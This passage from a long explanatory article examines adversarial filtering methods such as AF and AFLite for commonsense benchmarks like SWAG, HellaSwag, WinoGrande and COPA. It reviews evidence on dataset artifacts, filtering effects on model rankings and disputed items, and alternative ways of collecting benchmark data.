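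AFLite also scores the two sentences of a pair separately, so it can delete just one of them. About a third of the questions in the filtered set no longer have their paired sentence. This partly undoes the protection of the original design, in which each option is right once and wrong once.

At release, people answered 94.0% of the filtered test questions correctly. RoBERTa answered 79.1% correctly after training on 40,938 questions, including those that AFLite had deleted. It got 50.0%, exactly chance, when it saw only the words around the gap that the answer fills. Sakaguchi and colleagues mention in a footnote that RoBERTa also scored only at chance when they trained it on the 9,248 filtered training questions alone. Yet it reached 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions drawn from the unfiltered training set. The deleted questions apparently taught the model something that also helps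 with the questions AFLite kept, which would be surprising if they contained only shortcuts. A set chosen for its unpredictability may also simply be hard to learn from.

### Two different kinds of selection

AF and AFLite change different parts of a dataset. AF changes the wrong answers and keeps the context and the real ending. AF itself therefore doesn't affect which expectations are stored as gold answers, although the human checks that follow can. AFLite deletes human-written items whose answers are too easy to guess and leaves the rest unchanged. Each deletion removes a situation and its gold answer as well as a cue. If most writers describe happy people as smiling, AFLite may delete their items because of that regularity.

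The filters also use different information. Three of the four models in SWAG's filter did not receive the first caption, and the fourth received only its length and some predictability scores. WinoGrande's filter, AFLite, uses embeddings of the whole item from a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on several thousand similar items. A linear classifier could therefore get an item right because the embedding captures what people expect, rather than because the item contains an artifact. An embedding that captured everything people expect would make every item predictable, and AFLite would treat them all as candidates for deletion.

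### The argument for AFLite

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020) gave AFLite a theoretical justification. It defines the representation bias of a dataset as the expected accuracy of simple classifiers on held-out items when they use a given embedding. Ideally, a researcher would set a minimum size for the filtered dataset and then choose the subset with the lowest bias. But there are far too many subsets to try, since the number of ways to choose 12,000 items from 47,000, for example, has more than 11,000 digits.

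The researchers simplified the problem by showing that the bias is an average over individual items. If all held-out sets of a fixed size are equally likely, the bias of a subset *S* is

R(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ s(i),

where |*S*| is the number of items, the sum runs over all items *i* in *S*, and s(i) is the probability that a classifier trained without item *i* predicts its answer correctly. AFLite's score is an estimate of s(i). Deleting the items with the highest scores is therefore a sensible way to lower the average.

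AFLite doesn't guarantee the best subset, because each item's score depends on which other items are present. If two almost identical items are each predictable only because the other is in the training sample, deleting one would make the other unpredictable, but AFLite may delete both in the same round. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that checking how each deletion changes the other scores could improve the method, though it would take more computation.

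*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* tested AFLite on artificial data with a known solution. The points formed concentric circles in two classes, which no straight line could separate, and 75% of the points had an extra feature that revealed their class. When the circles were most clearly separated, a linear classifier, which could use only the extra feature, scored 83.5% before filtering and 50.7% afterwards. A more flexible classifier that could also learn the circles dropped only from 97.0% to 90.7%, but it lost about 13 points when the circles were closer together. AFLite removed the planted cue but also made the task harder for a model that could learn the circles.

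### Training on what is left

If AFLite removes shortcuts, a model trained on the filtered data should do better on tests where the shortcuts don't work. Le Bras and colleagues trained three RoBERTa models: one on all 550,000 SNLI training items, one on the 182,000 that AFLite kept, and one on a random 182,000. They compared the models on test sets that other researchers had built. HANS, for example, contains sentence pairs that share many words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

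| Accuracy in % | All data | Random third | AFLite third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, shared words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, shared word sequences | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, shared phrases | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| Items that need world knowledge | 51.8 | 56.4 | 53.9 |

Models trained on the filtered data did clearly better on HANS, even compared with models trained on three times as much unfiltered data. But the results cover only the HANS items in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, so a model that had only become less likely to answer "it follows" would also have improved. AFLite had changed the mix of labels in SNLI, leaving many more sentences that might be true than sentences that contradict the caption, which may have contributed to such a shift.

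On other tests of inference, the model trained on filtered data mostly scored within three points, above or below, of the model trained on all of SNLI. On the items that need world knowledge, which are the closest to common sense, the model trained on a random third of the data did best. Filtering did help on Adversarial NLI, a three-level test that people wrote to defeat models. After further training on each level, the model that started from filtered data scored 65.1% on the first level, while the one that started from all of SNLI scored 58.5%. Its lead on the other two levels was 0.8 and 2.7 points.

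Le Bras and colleagues also filtered ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested models trained on it with unusually difficult pictures. Their best model scored 10.4% after training on the filtered 40% of the data and 8.5% after training on a random 40%, but 20.6% after training on all of it. The evidence suggests that, for a fixed amount of training data, AFLite often selects more useful items than chance does. The advantage is greatest on tests designed to make shortcuts fail. Whether it makes up for the deleted data, and so improves generalisation overall, depends on the task.

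To make a benchmark, the researchers filtered SNLI more strictly, leaving 92,000 training items. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. It had scored 88.3% on the original test when trained on a random sample of the same size, so having less training data explains only a small part of the drop. The filtering also lowered its accuracy without the captions, from 72.0% to 48.5%. RoBERTa scored 72.1% after filtering in a single step with one model instead of many, which suggests that the repeated rounds are worth the effort.

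Human accuracy fell as well, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that AFLite may have removed some items that were easy for legitimate reasons. In one item it kept, the caption describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the sentence to judge is "A man giving a speech". SNLI's gold answer is that this might be true, but many people would say it follows from the caption. A classifier that gave their answer would be marked wrong, which would make AFLite more likely to keep the item.

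## Does filtering remove the artifacts?

Whether filtering works depends on whether the goal is to remove the cues that one model can use, remove all the cues, or leave items that better represent what people expect. Good evidence shows that it weakens the cues for a given model, since AF reduced the accuracy of SWAG's own filter to near chance and AFLite made SNLI's labels harder for RoBERTa to guess without the captions. The two more ambitious claims need other evidence. Researchers have tested filtered datasets with stronger models, repeated the filtering with different models, and inspected and rewritten the surviving items.

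### A stronger model on the same questions

BERT answered 86.7% of SWAG's questions correctly, close to the 88% people scored. To find out how, Zellers and colleagues trained and tested it on altered versions of the dataset while preparing HellaSwag. With only the endings, BERT still scored 74.8%. With the context but the words of each ending shuffled, its score fell by less than 10 points. With no context and shuffled endings, it scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model scored on the intact dataset. Guessing gives 25%, so BERT kept about four fifths of its margin over guessing without the context, and more than half without either context or word order.

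Zellers and colleagues infer that BERT mostly learned to recognise patterns peculiar to SWAG. BERT needed only 64 training questions to overtake the older model, which had used the full training set, but more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy. But scrambled endings keep some of their meaning. The words "riding", "horse" and "hose" make an odd combination in any order, so part of the 60.4% may come from endings that are implausible in any context, rather than from style.

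They also tested the SWAG-trained BERT model on HellaSwag, where it scored 34.6%. The low score is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had picked HellaSwag's wrong endings to fool BERT.

SWAG's filter used models much weaker than BERT, but a stronger filter would not have been enough. When BERT was used to filter endings from SWAG's generator, BERT's accuracy still stalled near 75%, because adversarial filtering can discard endings that have an unwanted feature but cannot add a feature that the generator never produces.

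Suppose that 60% of the generated endings repeat a word, which people rarely do. AF can remove this cue by keeping only the other 40%. Now suppose that half of the human endings contain an adverb such as "nervously" and that the generator never writes one. No selection from the generated endings can remove this cue, because any ending with such an adverb must be the human one. A classifier that used only this rule would get half of the four-option questions right and a quarter of the rest by guessing, or 62.5% in total.

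If a better generator wrote endings indistinguishable from human ones, a classifier could only guess the right answer. But many of the generated endings would also be sensible continuations, so people would have to guess too.

### Eighteen models as filters

The choice of filter also affects which items remain and which models do well on them. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite to the evaluation items of two inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, and two commonsense datasets, Social IQa and Cosmos QA. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the filter, then tested all 18 on every filtered set.

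Stronger filters lowered the scores of nearly all the models. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering. None scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. On the two commonsense datasets, most models stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suspect that AFLite's simple classifiers identified easy items less reliably on these datasets because the tasks were still hard for the models.

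Scores fell for every model, so the filtered items were also difficult for models that had not been used to select them. But the score of the model used for selection usually fell the most. When the researchers filtered with the same pretrained model they were testing, it fell several places in the ranking in almost every case, and it never rose.

They saw signs of the same effect in Adversarial NLI, whose writers had tried to make a particular model fail. The writers targeted RoBERTa in the second and third levels, and it scored well below chance on both. Difficulty alone would lower a model's score only to chance, so a score below chance indicates that the writers had collected errors characteristic of RoBERTa. RoBERTa was also used to filter WinoGrande, which may have put it at a disadvantage. HellaSwag seems less affected, since BERT-Large was both its filter and the best model in the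 original tests.

Filtering changed the rankings even among models unrelated to the filter. On SNLI and MultiNLI, strong filters badly distorted the order, partly because all the scores fell within about ten points of each other, so a few questions could move a model several places. On Social IQa and Cosmos QA, stronger models still tended to score higher, but the exact order depended on the filter. Filtering can therefore leave the best models room to improve while making a benchmark less reliable for comparing models.

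#### Which items survive

SNLI and MultiNLI include five workers' separate judgments of each evaluation item. Phang and colleagues used these to check which kinds of items AFLite keeps. The stronger the filter, the less the workers had agreed on the remaining items. Workers had agreed strongly on the items that AFLite deleted in its first round, whichever model it used. The researchers could not tell whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

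This check covered only the inference datasets, so it does not establish that filtering Social IQa or Cosmos QA would have the same effect, but there is a general reason to expect it. Suppose that people dispute the gold answer to 10 of every 100 items, and that filtering removes the items a classifier predicts correctly. A classifier that predicts the gold answer for 90% of the clear items and 40% of the disputed ones would leave nine clear items and six disputed ones, raising the disputed share from 10% to 40%. If a better classifier predicted 97% of the clear items and still 40% of the disputed ones, about three clear items would remain with the same six disputed ones, and the disputed share would be nearly 70%. The classifier's answers to those six items may not be wrong, since people dispute the gold answers too.

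*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation, although it did no filtering. It compares people and models on 160 questions about the best explanation of a situation. People answered 78.8% of them correctly. Their accuracy was 84.6% on questions that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 48.7%, about what guessing would give, on questions that at least three quarters got wrong. Keeping only the questions these models failed would therefore have kept many that people fail too.

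Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more judgments on disputed items and testing whether models can predict the distribution of people's answers. They also consider combining several models into one filter. This might make the benchmark fairer to each model, but it would still favour disputed items, because all the stronger filters did.

### Inspecting HellaSwag

Researchers can also check the questions themselves for flaws. Chizhov and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's validation set for a list of flaws. According to Gemini, 85.1% of the questions have at least one distractor that is garbled or makes no sense on its own. The rate was 67.8% for the video captions and 93.3% for the how-to articles. In one example, the advice on changing a car seat offers a choice of four materials but names vinyl each time.

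The exact figure of 85.1% is unreliable. Two people labelled 100 of the questions as a check, and they agreed on this criterion only 40% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was −0.24. Gemini agreed with one labeller on 79% of the questions and with the other on 47%. The figure evidently depends on how strange a sentence must be before someone calls it nonsense.

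HellaSwag's wrong endings were meant to seem ridiculous to people, but many seem ridiculous in any context, so a model that can recognise nonsense doesn't need to understand the situation. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, scored 64% on the questions that Gemini had marked for implausible distractors and 62% overall, which implies only about 50% on the others.

Generated endings contain more language errors than human ones, but the difference is much smaller, and so a weaker cue to the correct answer, than the raw percentages suggest. Gemini found grammar mistakes or typos in 24.1% of the gold answers, and in at least one distractor in 68.6% of the questions. But each question has three distractors, so if every distractor were as error-prone as the gold answers, and the errors were independent, about 56% of the questions would still have a flawed distractor.

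Differences in length are a flaw that makes the scores noisier without giving the answer away. With a scoring method that favours long endings, Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the gold answer was the longest option and 59% of the time when it was not. But the gold answer is the longest in only 23% of the questions, close to the 25% expected by chance, so a model could not pass the test by always choosing the longest ending.

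#### Removing the prompt

Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the prompt plays no decisive role in most questions, because about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same without it. The detailed results support a more limited conclusion. Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the larger models they tested, made the same choice with and without the prompt on 71% of the questions, and most of these choices were correct. On another 24%, it was right only with the prompt. Where its choice stayed the same, the prompt may still have supported an answer that was already the most likely, as the bakery story does for Maria going home.

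The rate also depends on the evaluation method. OLMo 2 32B made the same choice 74% of the time when the researchers compared the probabilities of the endings, but only 50% of the time when they showed it all four options and asked it to answer with a number.

Ten models answered the questions without the prompt. All ten were right on 18% of the questions, which would almost never happen if they had guessed independently. At least one was right on 75%, compared with about 94% expected from independent guessing. The models therefore tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, which suggests that they relied on similar information. Like an answer-only score, this overlap can't show whether they relied on a flaw in the endings or a sensible prior.

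The researchers made the same comparison for other benchmarks with one model, Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table includes the English part of Global PIQA, a newer, multilingual benchmark related to PIQA.

| Accuracy in % | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | PIQA | Global PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| With the question | 79.2 | 58.9 | 86.4 | 84.6 |
| Without the question | 64.6 | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 |

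WinoGrande is the only one of the four on which the model dropped to chance. This may have little to do with AFLite, because bare nouns would reveal little about the answer even in an unfiltered dataset. The drop was also small, since the model scored only 58.9% with the full sentence.

Without the question, the model kept about three quarters of its margin over guessing on HellaSwag and PIQA, and 86% on Global PIQA. An automatic check found language problems in 15% of Global PIQA's distractors, compared with 34% of PIQA's. Evidently, the model does not need the question to beat guessing even when the distractors are cleaner. But the English part of Global PIQA has only 100 questions, so its scores could easily be off by several points.

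### Changing the wording

If a model relies on the wording of an item, its score should fall when researchers change the wording but keep the meaning. People's expectations should stay the same.

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) scored models on the sentence pairs already in Winograd-style tests, giving credit only if a model solved both sentences. A fixed preference for the trophy over the suitcase therefore gets no credit. RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande, answered 71.5% of the paired sentences correctly but solved both sentences in only 58.5% of the pairs.

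After AFLite's filtering, only 568 of the 1,267 sentences in WinoGrande's development set still had a partner. RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the full set, so it must have got about 84% of the unpaired sentences right. Elazar and colleagues suspect that artifacts make these sentences easier. If they are right, AFLite can delete a sentence and leave its partner behind as one of the easiest in the dataset.

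They then removed both nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and had the model choose between the nouns. It solved both fragments in 31.1% of the WinoGrande pairs and 40.4% of the pairs from the original Winograd Schema Challenge, compared with 25% for random guessing. They concluded that WinoGrande contains fewer artifacts, presumably because of AFLite.

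The evidence for this is thin. With only 284 WinoGrande pairs and 136 from the older test, the difference between them could be due to chance. The 25% baseline also assumes that a guessing model treats the two fragments independently. The two fragments in a pair always have different correct nouns, so a model that changed its answer whenever "large" became "small" would solve half of the pairs by luck. On single fragments, the model got 53.1% right in WinoGrande, which is within the range of chance, and 60.7% right in the older test, which is above it.

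Even a real difference would not prove that filtering caused it, because experts wrote one set and crowdworkers the other. The older sentences had also been on the web for years, and RoBERTa may have memorised some of them. Elazar and colleagues also raise the possibility that many WinoGrande sentences sound unnatural and therefore match fewer of the patterns that models learn from ordinary text. Comparing WinoGrande's own items before and after filtering would avoid most of these problems.

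Elazar and colleagues also tested six models that had received no training on Winograd-style questions, and none beat chance on the WinoGrande pairs. This result is out of date, since LLaMA 2 70B later scored 78% on single WinoGrande sentences without such training.

#### Paraphrased sentences

That score comes from *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025), which paraphrased WinoGrande's development set so that the blank comes at the end. "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because the ___ is too large" could become "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase, and the thing that is too large is the ___". Language models wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked all of them and corrected 433 by hand.

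All ten of the main models Gevers and colleagues tested did worse on the new sentences, by 6 to 12 percentage points. LLaMA 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%. The researchers take this as a sign that models rely on artifacts or memorised items and that AFLite's filtering may no longer be effective.

Memorisation is an unlikely explanation. The researchers searched the public training data of another model, Pythia, and found none of the questions, yet its largest version still fell from 63% to 52%. The artifact explanation is also uncertain, because the researchers changed the scoring too. For the original sentences, they inserted each noun and added up the log-probabilities of the words that followed it. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they had to score the noun itself, which favours common nouns over rare ones regardless of the sentence.

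Gevers and colleagues acknowledge this and note that some of their sentences sound less natural than the originals. They plan a third version that changes the wording but leaves the blank in the middle, which would separate the two effects.

They excluded 82 of the 1,267 items as faulty. Some had grammatical errors, and in others a simple association between words gave away the answer. All 82 had passed both WinoGrande's human validation and AFLite.

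#### Seven ways to ask the same thing

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) cover more kinds of change in *HellaSwag-Pro*. They took 1,600 questions from HellaSwag and a new Chinese counterpart, wrote seven variants of each with the help of a language model, and tested 41 models. In one English question, a woman bends down to a barbell and grabs the bar, and the gold answer is that she lifts the weight over her head. The variants reword the story, ask what came before, ask for her reason, scramble the order of events, change the situation so that a different ending fits, ask what she will not do, or remove the conditions needed for any of the endings.

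People scored 95.6% on the original questions and 96.0% on the English variants, while GPT-4o fell from 88.6% to 70.2%. Rewording the story and the gold answer made little difference to the models. Most of the loss came from changing the situation and negating the question. On negated questions, the average accuracy was 9.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

The models evidently kept choosing what would normally happen. When the question is what the woman will not do, the gold answer is that she "swings and lands in her arms", and lifting the weight becomes a distractor. In the main experiments, an open model's answer was the ending it gave the highest probability. Models give a nonsensical phrase a low probability after almost any text, so some of the failure comes from the scoring. When the researchers showed seven open English-language models three worked examples and had them write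 out their reasoning, average accuracy on the English variants rose from 40.7% to 60.4%.

Rewording had only a small effect, which means the models don't depend on the exact words of the gold answer. HellaSwag may still contain artifacts, though, because the researchers left the wrong endings unchanged, along with any cues in that machine-written text. Testing for such cues would require rewriting all four endings in one style and checking that people still gave the same answers.

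### Rebuilding the test as models improve

Zellers and colleagues did not expect a single round of filtering to last. They argue that benchmarks should change as models do, with each new generation of models used to filter the next version. They would consider the task solved only when nobody can build a harder version.

This is a fair defence of AF as a way to make a test hard for the models of its day. By that standard, HellaSwag succeeded in 2019, and its weaknesses today are a reason to replace it. But developers kept using the old version. Chizhov and colleagues point out that it still appears in the 2025 technical reports for Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.

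The proposed stopping rule has a flaw, however. The cycle could end either because models have learned everything people expect or because the generator has become so good that people accept its "wrong" endings. Researchers could tell which only by asking people about the endings.

Questions can be selected because models fail them and still be clear to people. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a recent benchmark made of questions that models had missed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues looked for simple, familiar tasks on which a leading model's failure would be surprising, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts, arranged in families of four similar ones. Requiring the tasks to be easy for people guards against the disputed items that AFLite tends to keep.

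The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and similar prompts. Part of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would give four correct answers in a row only about 89% of the time. The stricter score still separates models that look almost equal on a single try, with the top five ranging from 80.5 to 92.4%.

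Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A benchmark like this is useful for finding where models are unreliable, but much less useful for judging how well they handle everyday tasks in general, because the selection favours whatever they are bad at.

Bowman and Dahl (2021) make a similar objection to adversarial methods as a whole in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* They argue that selecting the items a current model fails tends to remove tests of skills that the task requires but the model already has. The benchmark becomes harder without becoming a better test of the task. For example, if a filter removed every item like Maria's bakery shift and kept only those like her packed suitcase, the benchmark could no longer detect a model that had stopped predicting that people go home after work.

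The same problem undermines the idea that filtering makes a dataset more representative. Suppose 100 items describe people receiving gifts, and the gold answer is "pleased" in 90 of them and "disappointed" in 10. If AFLite deletes 80 of the predictable "pleased" items and none of the others, 10 items remain for each answer. The filtered set may be harder to exploit, but although people's expectations haven't changed, it now implies that a gift is as likely to disappoint as to please.

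AFLite tends to keep disputed items, whereas HellaSwag's human checks removed them. Neither procedure compares the filtered dataset with a survey of what people expect, so the dataset could match the population's expectations only by chance.

Further filtering could also narrow the range of situations a benchmark covers. Chizhov and colleagues warn that deleting the HellaSwag items that fail their checks would remove most of the video captions. The remaining questions would probably be better written, but nearly all would come from how-to guides.

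## Collecting the data differently

Filtering can only select from sentences that already exist. The alternative is to change the writers' task. The Story Cloze Test was an obvious place to try this, because researchers already knew many of the cues that revealed which of its endings were wrong.

### New endings for old stories' problems

Sharma and colleagues collected 5,000 new five-sentence stories and tried two ways of getting wrong endings for them. In the first, a worker read four sentences and wrote both endings, as before, but the endings now had to stay on the story's subject, differ in length by at most two words, and match in tone where possible. In the second, a worker received the complete story and changed its last sentence until the story stopped making sense. The new sentence had to make sense by itself and be within three words of the old one's length, and it could not simply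 add a "not".

The rules alone barely helped. The endings-only classifier that had scored 71.5% on the old test scored 70.9% on endings from the first method and 69.5% on those from the second. Sharma and colleagues preferred the second method and had three workers check every story, keeping only those on which all three agreed. The finished version has 1,571 cases each for validation and testing. The classifier scored 64.4% on it, so most of the improvement appeared only after the checks. The paper does not state whether the researchers retrained the classifier on the new endings. If they did not, part of the drop may only mean that the new writers had different habits from the old ones.

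A later experiment avoids this doubt. In *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, a BERT-based model trained on the new version's own validation cases scored 69.1% from the endings alone, compared with 80.6% on the old version. Its margin over guessing fell from 30.6 points to 19.1, so the new procedure removed more than a third of the cue this model could use.

The same experiment points to a habit that the new rules did not address. Leaving out the fourth sentence of the story lowered the model's score by seven points, while leaving out any one of the first three made almost no difference. In one item, Janet's wrestling match ends in a tie and the wrong ending has her winning the first-place trophy, so a model can reject that ending using only the word "tie".

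The second method also changes the gold answers, probably for the better. The right ending is now the one the story's own writer gave it without thinking about a wrong ending, though it still comes from only one person.

### Wrong answers that are right elsewhere

Editing can make two endings more alike, but one is still always right and the other always wrong. If the same answer is right in one item and wrong in another, its wording alone can't show whether it is right. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* applied this idea to COPA, where words such as "a" and "the" had been clues to the right answer. One original question asks why a stain came out of a shirt and offers two answers, bleaching the shirt or patching it. The mirrored question keeps both answers but says that the shirt no longer has a hole, so patching becomes the right answer.

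Five fluent English speakers with a background in language processing wrote 500 such premises, one for each training question. They had to keep as much of the original premise's wording as possible and avoid words directly associated with the new right answer. The original and mirrored questions together form Balanced COPA.

Training on the mirrored questions lowered BERT's overall accuracy slightly, from 76.5% to 74.5%. Its accuracy fell from 83.9% to 74.7% on the test questions that another model could answer without the premise, but rose from 71.9% to 74.4% on the rest. RoBERTa's overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.0%, but Balanced COPA has twice as many training questions, and RoBERTa scored only 86.1% when trained on a version cut to the original size.

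The mirrored questions are also less clear to people. In samples of 100 questions, agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.973 for the original set and 0.798 for the balanced one, and the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 100% to 97%. In one original question, a package arrives in the mail, and the more plausible result is curiosity rather than a trip to the post office. In the mirrored question the premise has "someone's package", which makes the trip the better answer, and a reader who misses the word "someone's" will choose wrongly.

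Mirroring also doesn't make the data a better sample of expectations. The writers started with an answer and invented a situation to fit it. For example, one writer needed an effect for a hole in a sock and came up with a man hiding his feet. The link is plausible, but nobody had asked people why a man might hide his feet, and most might have given another reason.

#### Sincere answers to another question

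For *SocialIQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) collected wrong answers that people had written as correct answers to a different question. In one example, Alex has spilled freshly cooked food all over the floor and made a huge mess. One worker answers what Alex will want to do next, for example with "mop up". Another worker reads about the same mess but answers what Alex needed to do before it, with "have slippery hands" or "get ready to eat". The researchers then use the second worker's answers as distractors for the first question, a method they call question switching.

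The method is meant to reduce the difference in tone between true and false statements, and it did. Sap and colleagues rated the answers with a dictionary that scores words for pleasantness and for how much control they convey. On both scales, switched answers averaged within about 0.1 standard deviations of right answers. Answers that workers had written to be wrong differed much more from the right ones.

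The finished dataset contains both types of wrong answer. For each question, the researchers collected two handwritten wrong answers and two switched ones, then kept the two that followed least from the right answer. They also ran a light form of adversarial filtering on the evaluation questions. After training on this dataset, BERT-large still scored 45.5% when given only the answers, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 66.0% with the full text. The untrained model that Li and colleagues used had scored only 36.2% from the answers, so a trained model can evidently use cues in Social IQa that an untrained one misses. Sap and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two types of wrong answer, so it is unclear how much of the remaining cue comes from the handwritten ones.

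Switching can create a new cue, because the form of an answer may reveal which question it belongs to. In one item, Kai has just used Will's computer to buy something from Amazon, and the question asks what Kai will want to do next. One option is "wanted to save money on shipping", a past-tense phrase that reads like a motive. A model could reject it without knowing anything about Kai. But other switched answers test whether a model knows when an event happens, which an absurd distractor can't do. When a guest was checking in to a hotel, BERT predicted that she would next want to arrive at one, an event that fits the situation but should already have happened.

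Question switching requires an extra round of writing and also needs careful validation, since an answer to one question may also suit another. Three workers checked each item, and five more checked those in the evaluation sets. People later answered 84% of a sample of test questions correctly.

#### Four endings that could all happen

*Possible Stories* (Ashida and Sugawara, 2022) has no false endings. In one of its stories, taken from ROCStories, Cindy plants vegetables and puts up a short fence to keep out groundhogs. In the original ending, the groundhogs climb over it. Three or four workers each wrote two alternative endings, and the researchers kept three of the resulting six to eight. In one, the fence keeps out the ground animals but something else eats the vegetables. In another, Cindy has a good harvest.

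Other workers then wrote questions that make one of the four endings the best answer, such as what would be the most positive outcome for Cindy's crops. Two workers each wrote two questions per story, and each worker's two questions had to have different endings as answers. Three validators answered every question, and it was kept if the majority agreed with its writer. The dataset has 4,533 questions about 1,313 stories.

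Ashida and Sugawara trained the same model, DeBERTa-large, on their dataset and on three others with four options per question. RACE comes from English exams for schoolchildren, QuAIL is a reading test for which workers wrote nine prescribed question types, and Cosmos QA asks about everyday situations.

| Accuracy in % | Possible Stories | QuAIL | RACE | Cosmos QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything shown | 88.5 | 81.7 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
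| Options only | 29.1 | 39.6 | 46.6 | 57.2 |
| Options and passage | 33.4 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 59.4 |
| Options and question | 86.4 | 51.8 | 60.1 | 72.5 |

Given only the options, the model barely beat guessing on Possible Stories but did more than twice as well as guessing on Cosmos QA. Possible Stories also had fewer words that were significantly more common in right answers, with 12 at the 1% level compared with 421 in Cosmos QA. Correcting for the number of words tested reduced these counts to 0 and 84. Chance could easily produce 12 such words in Possible Stories, which has a vocabulary of 3,990. It is also the smaller dataset, which makes weak associations harder to detect, but the options-only scores suggest that the difference is real.

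However, the question and the options together still contain a cue. The model lost only 2.1 points when it saw them without the story. For example, anyone can pick the good harvest as the most positive outcome without having heard of the groundhogs. One question writer complained that it was practically impossible to write questions nobody could answer without the passage. A researcher who ran only the usual answers-only test would therefore have missed the dataset's main weakness.

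Possible Stories records a wider range of expectations than a pair of right and wrong endings would, since it keeps 8,885 alternative endings. But Ashida and Sugawara told the writers to be as creative as possible and chose a diverse set of endings for each story, so the endings are weak evidence of how likely people think each outcome is. Several writers may also overlook the same possibility. When a first-person narrator missed breakfast on a working day, many writers had a girlfriend bring lunch to the workplace, and none had a boyfriend do it.

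### Experiments that compare procedures

Comparing two finished datasets leaves open whether the procedure, the writers or the topic made the difference. Two studies come closer to isolating the procedure. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, had a pool of 19 professional annotators produce five inference datasets of 8,500 items each. In the standard procedure, annotators read a sentence from Wikipedia and filled three empty boxes with something true, something that might be true and something false. In the variants, they

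- read a whole paragraph instead of a sentence,
- edited a copy of the original sentence in each box,
- edited a similar sentence from elsewhere in each box, or
- wrote sentences that were true, or false, of one text but not of a similar second text.

RoBERTa, given only the sentences annotators wrote, classified 57.9% of them correctly under the standard procedure. The score fell to 48.3% with paragraphs, 45.1% when annotators edited a similar sentence and 40.4% when they edited a copy of the original. Guessing among three labels would give about 33%. The fourth variant has only two labels, so its score of 56.9% is not comparable with these, but it was lower than the 62.4% for a two-label sample of an older dataset. Editing was most effective here, as it was for the Story Cloze endings, presumably because annotators edit the same text to make all three sentences. Annotators spent three to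 four minutes per prompt under every procedure, so editing took no longer.

The researchers had mainly hoped that the new procedures would produce better training data, but they did not. They trained RoBERTa on each dataset and then on eight other language tasks. Its average score on those tasks was 67.3 without any inference data, 72.2 after the standard dataset, and between 69.2 and 70.3 after the four new ones. A second model, XLNet, also did best after the standard dataset, though by a smaller margin. The annotators worked through the procedures in sequence and had received more feedback by the later ones, which should have favoured the new procedures. Bowman and colleagues suggest that an empty text box encourages creativity that is useful for training, and that the artifacts are a tolerable side effect. They think the new procedures may still be worthwhile for evaluation data.

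Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, ran a randomised trial in which Mechanical Turk workers wrote multiple-choice questions about short passages. One group received only the instructions, and another also had to explain the reasoning behind each question. The other two groups went through a tutorial and three practice rounds, with feedback and selection after each round. Experts judged the work of one of these groups, and fellow crowdworkers did most of the judging for the other.

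Having workers write explanations had little effect, and many reused the same explanation or gave a trivial one. Expert feedback did make the questions harder for models. On questions where all the validators agreed, people beat RoBERTa by 13.9 points when the writers had received expert feedback, compared with 9.7 points with feedback from other workers and 7.0 with instructions only. A model that saw only the answer options also had its lowest accuracy on the expert group's data, which suggests that those options contained fewer cues to the correct answer.

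The expert procedure cost $3.76 per question, or $4.23 with the experts' own time, against $1.75 for instructions alone. It also produced more disputed questions, with validators unanimous on 58% of the expert group's questions and 71% of the baseline group's. On all the questions with ten validators, including the disputed ones, people's lead over a stronger model, UnifiedQA, was no larger for the expert group (3.0 points) than for the baseline group (3.3). Only a fifth of the workers who completed the tutorials reached the final round, so the trial can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of selecting workers. That selection could also make the dataset less representative of human expectations, because people who write difficult questions well may not expect the same things as everybody else.

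### Keeping a hundred answers

None of these procedures records how many people hold an expectation. The American game show *Family Feud* has long done this. A polling company asks 100 people a question, and contestants earn points for naming the popular answers. *ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020) collected 9,762 questions from the show's fan sites for training and asked 100 crowdworkers each of 154 new questions.

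One question asks for something people usually do before they leave the house for work. Of the 100 answers, 43 were about showering or cleaning and 30 were about breakfast. The rest formed smaller groups, such as locking the door, saying goodbye and praying. Two experts independently grouped the answers to each question, and their differences were resolved in a final version.

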